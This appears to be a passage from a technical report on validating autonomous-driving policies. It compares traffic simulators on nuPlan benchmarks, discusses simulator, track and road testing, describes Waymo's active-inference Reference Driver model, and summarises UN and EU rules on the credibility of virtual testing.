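Their conclusion that IDM traffic distorts the rankings holds for some pairs of planners, but the overall order hardly changes. PlanTF beats the IDM planner by 9 points in replayed traffic, ties with it in IDM traffic and loses by 5 points in SMART traffic. Across all 13 planners, the rank correlation with the SMART scores is 0.99 for the IDM scores and 0.96 for the replay scores, where 1 means an identical order.

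Small differences between scores also call for caution. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic. These are 2 to 3 points below the scores in the table, a gap about as large as the drop in CaRL's score when SMART drivers replaced the IDM cars.

The choice between learned traffic models can matter more than the choice between IDM and learned traffic. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with drivers controlled by a diffusion model. Both teams used a set of difficult scenes called Test14-hard.

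| Planner | IDM traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | SMART traffic | IDM traffic (Peng and colleagues) | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two teams' IDM results agree to within 1.5 points, so their set-ups were probably very similar. However, PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 16 points in SMART traffic, while PlanTF leads by 6 in diffusion traffic. An engineer choosing between these planners would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two traffic models they used, although both models are presented as more realistic than the IDM.

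Peng and colleagues argue that rule-based planners had benefited from the simple behaviour of IDM cars. Another explanation is that Peng and colleagues' simulated traffic stays closer to the recordings, because only the cars most likely to interact with the planner react and the rest replay their recorded paths. This traffic suits a planner that stays near the recorded path, as one that imitates people will tend to do. The high score of the recorded human path supports this explanation.

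The scoring may also favour imitation. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), parts of the nuPlan score depend on the recorded human's driving and penalise planners that drive differently, however well they drive. The paper finds this bias even in IDM traffic and suggests that the bias partly explains both teams' results.

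Neither kind of learned traffic is clearly better for testing a policy. Peng and colleagues' simulated drivers matched the recorded distribution of times to collision much better than IDM cars did, but the Diffusion Planner controlled the test car in that comparison, so it is uncertain how realistic they would be around a planner that drives less like a human. Hagedorn and colleagues always used SMART's most likely token, which makes tests repeatable but removes the less likely choices that real drivers sometimes make.

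### People in driving simulators

A person in a driving simulator can control the car behind the gap while the policy tries to merge. This can reveal that the policy has learned the wrong convention about who goes first, or that people respond in ways no proxy driver does, such as slowing down and then speeding up. In the Overcooked experiments, the advantage of training with a human model was smaller with real people than in simulation, which a test using only proxies could not have shown.

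However, it is hard to surprise the same driver repeatedly. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, used data from a Canadian simulator study in which 52 people each faced three conflicts at junctions. Response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition, so the researchers kept only each person's first response, which left 26 responses for each of two scenarios.

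Such small samples cannot measure rare behaviour. If all 26 people yielded to a merging car, the real refusal rate could still be as high as 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the earlier example, pushing in stops being worthwhile at a refusal rate of 2.4 per cent, and to rule out a rate that high, more than 120 people would all have to yield. Even then, the result would apply to people who know that a crash cannot hurt them.

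### Tracks and mixed reality

A track test puts the policy in a real car, with real brakes, steering and sensor delays. An engineer can instruct other drivers to brake late or refuse to make room, and see whether the policy responds in time. This shows how the policy handles a particular behaviour, but not how often people behave that way. The drivers also know the plan, so they may react faster than someone taken by surprise.

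In a mixed-reality test, the real car drives on an empty track while a simulator adds virtual vehicles to the car's sensor data. The car can practise near-collisions without endangering anyone. If proxy drivers control the virtual vehicles, the test can reveal faults in braking or sensing, but every error in the human model remains, as it did in the scale-car roundabout tests. If a person in a driving simulator controls one of the virtual cars instead, this removes the error for that driver only.

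### Supervised driving on public roads

Other drivers on public roads have not agreed to take part in a test and have no instructions, so their behaviour can reveal whether simulated drivers yield and cut in at the wrong rates. It can also reveal local habits and changes as people get used to the car. Common behaviour is fairly quick to measure. For example, a few hundred merge attempts can be enough to show whether drivers refuse to yield so often that pushing in is not worthwhile.

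Safety drivers make these tests acceptable, but their interventions hide some of the results. If the policy pushes into a short gap and the safety driver brakes, nobody learns whether the driver behind would have yielded. Engineers can simulate the rest of the encounter, but they need a model of the human behaviour they are unsure about. They can at least report how the simulated outcome changes with different driver models.

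Crash rates take far longer to measure. If human drivers crash once every 500,000 km, as assumed earlier, a policy would have to drive about 1.5 million km without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes no more often than they do. A major change to the policy could make much of that driving irrelevant to its new crash rate.

### Comparing the simulator with the road

Engineers can use road tests to check the simulator as well as the policy. They record an encounter, start the simulator with the same positions and speeds, and run the same software many times. They compare the simulated runs with the road tests on how often the driver behind yields, how hard that driver brakes and how much of the gap remains. The simulated drivers must choose their own actions during these runs, unlike the lead vehicle in the comparison for the four-car test on Interstate 24, which was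 replayed from a recording.

One policy is not enough, because errors can cancel out. If simulated drivers yield too often but brake too late, a policy might have the right collision rate for the wrong reasons. With several policies, engineers can calculate the correlation between simulated scores $x_i$ and road scores $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

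A value of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a straight rising line, and a value near zero means they have little linear relationship. This table uses invented success rates for merging.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% |
| B | 92% | 87% |
| C | 94% | 90% |
| D | 96% | 91% |
| E, trained among the simulator's own drivers | 99% | 82% |

For the first four policies, the correlation is 0.98, which suggests that the simulator is excellent. Adding policy E lowers it to −0.18 because, unlike the other four, policy E has learned to exploit the simulated drivers. A simulator that ranks existing policies correctly can therefore still fail for a policy optimised in it, so engineers should include such policies in the comparison.

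Simulated scores can correlate highly with road scores and still be wrong. If every policy scored exactly 20 points lower on the road than in simulation, the correlation would still be 1. With only five policies, the correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The same method can compare one simulated test with another. Ten of Hagedorn and colleagues' planners have an open-loop score, which measures how closely they predict the human's path. The correlation between this score and their scores in SMART traffic is −0.40, so imitating a recording well is evidently a poor guide to driving well, even in simulation. PDM-Closed, for example, scores 42 in the open-loop test but 89 in SMART traffic.

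Few public results compare several policies on the same road, partly because few groups can run such tests. Hagedorn and colleagues say that SMART traffic narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but they base this on its resemblance to recorded traffic. Over eight seconds, SMART cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. The study did not test any of its 13 planners on a road, so it cannot show which simulated traffic best predicts road performance.

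### Proxy drivers and reference drivers

A test also needs a standard for judging the result. A reference driver can provide this. It is a model that takes the autonomous car's place in a dangerous situation, to show whether a competent person would have avoided the crash. It normally represents someone who is paying attention, whereas a proxy driver, which simulates the traffic around the car, should reproduce human failings, including distraction.

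Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. A reference driver who responds after 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 48.6 metres. One who responds after 1.4 seconds needs 56.6 metres and hits the obstacle. If the autonomous car also hits it, the crash is a failure compared with the first driver but may be excusable compared with the second.

Waymo (2026) announced the Reference Driver (ReD), a model it developed with TU Delft and describes as a benchmark for "careful, competent" human driving. The company says it uses ReD to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. Four of the seven people who wrote the paper on ReD work for Waymo.

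### How the Reference Driver works

Schumann and colleagues base the model on active inference, a theory in which people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. The simulated driver perceives another vehicle through its visual angle and the rate at which this angle grows, rather than receiving exact distances and speeds. It does not notice growth below a threshold, so it responds late to a braking car far ahead.

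The driver then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. It initially favours paths that follow the rules, such as staying in lane or yielding, but favours them less once the other vehicle breaks a rule.

At every step, the model scores the driver's current plan, with penalties for likely collisions, small safety margins, leaving the lane, losing speed and harsh braking or steering. A bad score counts as surprise, which accumulates over time. In simplified form,

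$$E_t = E_{t-1} - \lambda G_t$$

where $E_t$ is the accumulated surprise, $G_t$ is the plan's score, which is negative for a bad plan, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly surprise builds up. When $E_t$ reaches a threshold, the driver considers a limited number of new plans and chooses the best one it finds.

In one simulation, a car travelling at 15 m/s follows another at a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the leader brakes hard. The following driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, so the follower starts braking 1.4 seconds after the leader.

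### How well it matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit two situations. When a car ahead braked, the model's response times and braking strength followed the trends in earlier human data. For an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane, they used a British simulator study with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions. Most people avoided the oncoming car when it crossed at a steep or shallow angle, but most crashed at a medium angle, where it was unclear which way to steer. The model reproduced this pattern and crashed in 82.3 per cent of its medium-angle runs.

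They then tested the model with the same settings on the Canadian data, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Like the participants, the model usually avoided a car that had first stopped but often hit one that had not. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This is better evidence than the results from the first two situations because the researchers had not fitted the model to these data, although it covers only two versions of one conflict.

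The model must include human limitations to match human crashes. When Schumann and colleagues had it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate at the medium angle fell to 51.6 per cent. When it had no uncertainty about the other car's path, it avoided every crash in the oncoming-car and junction tests. These limitations make the model more realistic, but they also set a lower standard in such situations. An autonomous car that crashed in 60 per cent of the medium-angle encounters would do better than the reference driver, even though a policy that responded sooner might avoid nearly all the crashes.

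The model uses the same settings in every run, so its response times vary less than people's. It does not represent distraction, which may explain why about a tenth of the participants in one junction scenario crashed without any visible reaction. It also assumes that the other vehicle will not respond to the driver, so it cannot negotiate a merge. Schumann and colleagues tested it with only one other vehicle at a time and with data mainly from English-speaking countries. These limits, and the computation needed to compare plans, make it unsuitable for now for simulating ordinary traffic in reinforcement learning.

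The researchers tested a purely learned model, ADAPT, with the oncoming car, but it matched human behaviour too poorly to be an adequate substitute. They suggest that its training data contained too few emergencies. A policy can therefore train among learned drivers that behave realistically in everyday traffic but not in the seconds before a crash.

### What UN and EU rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

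The new rules include UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation combines virtual, track and road testing and requires monitoring after vehicles go into service. An amendment proposed on 10 June would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

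Regulators are still working out how to show that a simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers frameworks for assessing simulations, and the drafting group planned a refined version for September 2026. Britain and the European Commission have proposed using Regulation 185 as a basis for virtual tests under other vehicle regulations. A workshop on that proposal did not settle the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty or the safety margins.

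Since 2022, the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have required a credibility assessment when a manufacturer relies on virtual tests.

The published summaries of the UN rules describe general requirements for simulation tools but no separate test for models of human drivers. A manufacturer could apply the general requirements to its driver models by stating the conditions under which it has checked them. For example, it might report that it has compared their yielding with road data for gaps above 10 metres but has no data on shorter gaps or inattentive drivers. An assessor would then know not to rely on simulated merges into an 8-metre gap. If the manufacturer checks only the vehicle dynamics and sensors, a simulation could look credible even though its simulated drivers yield far too often.
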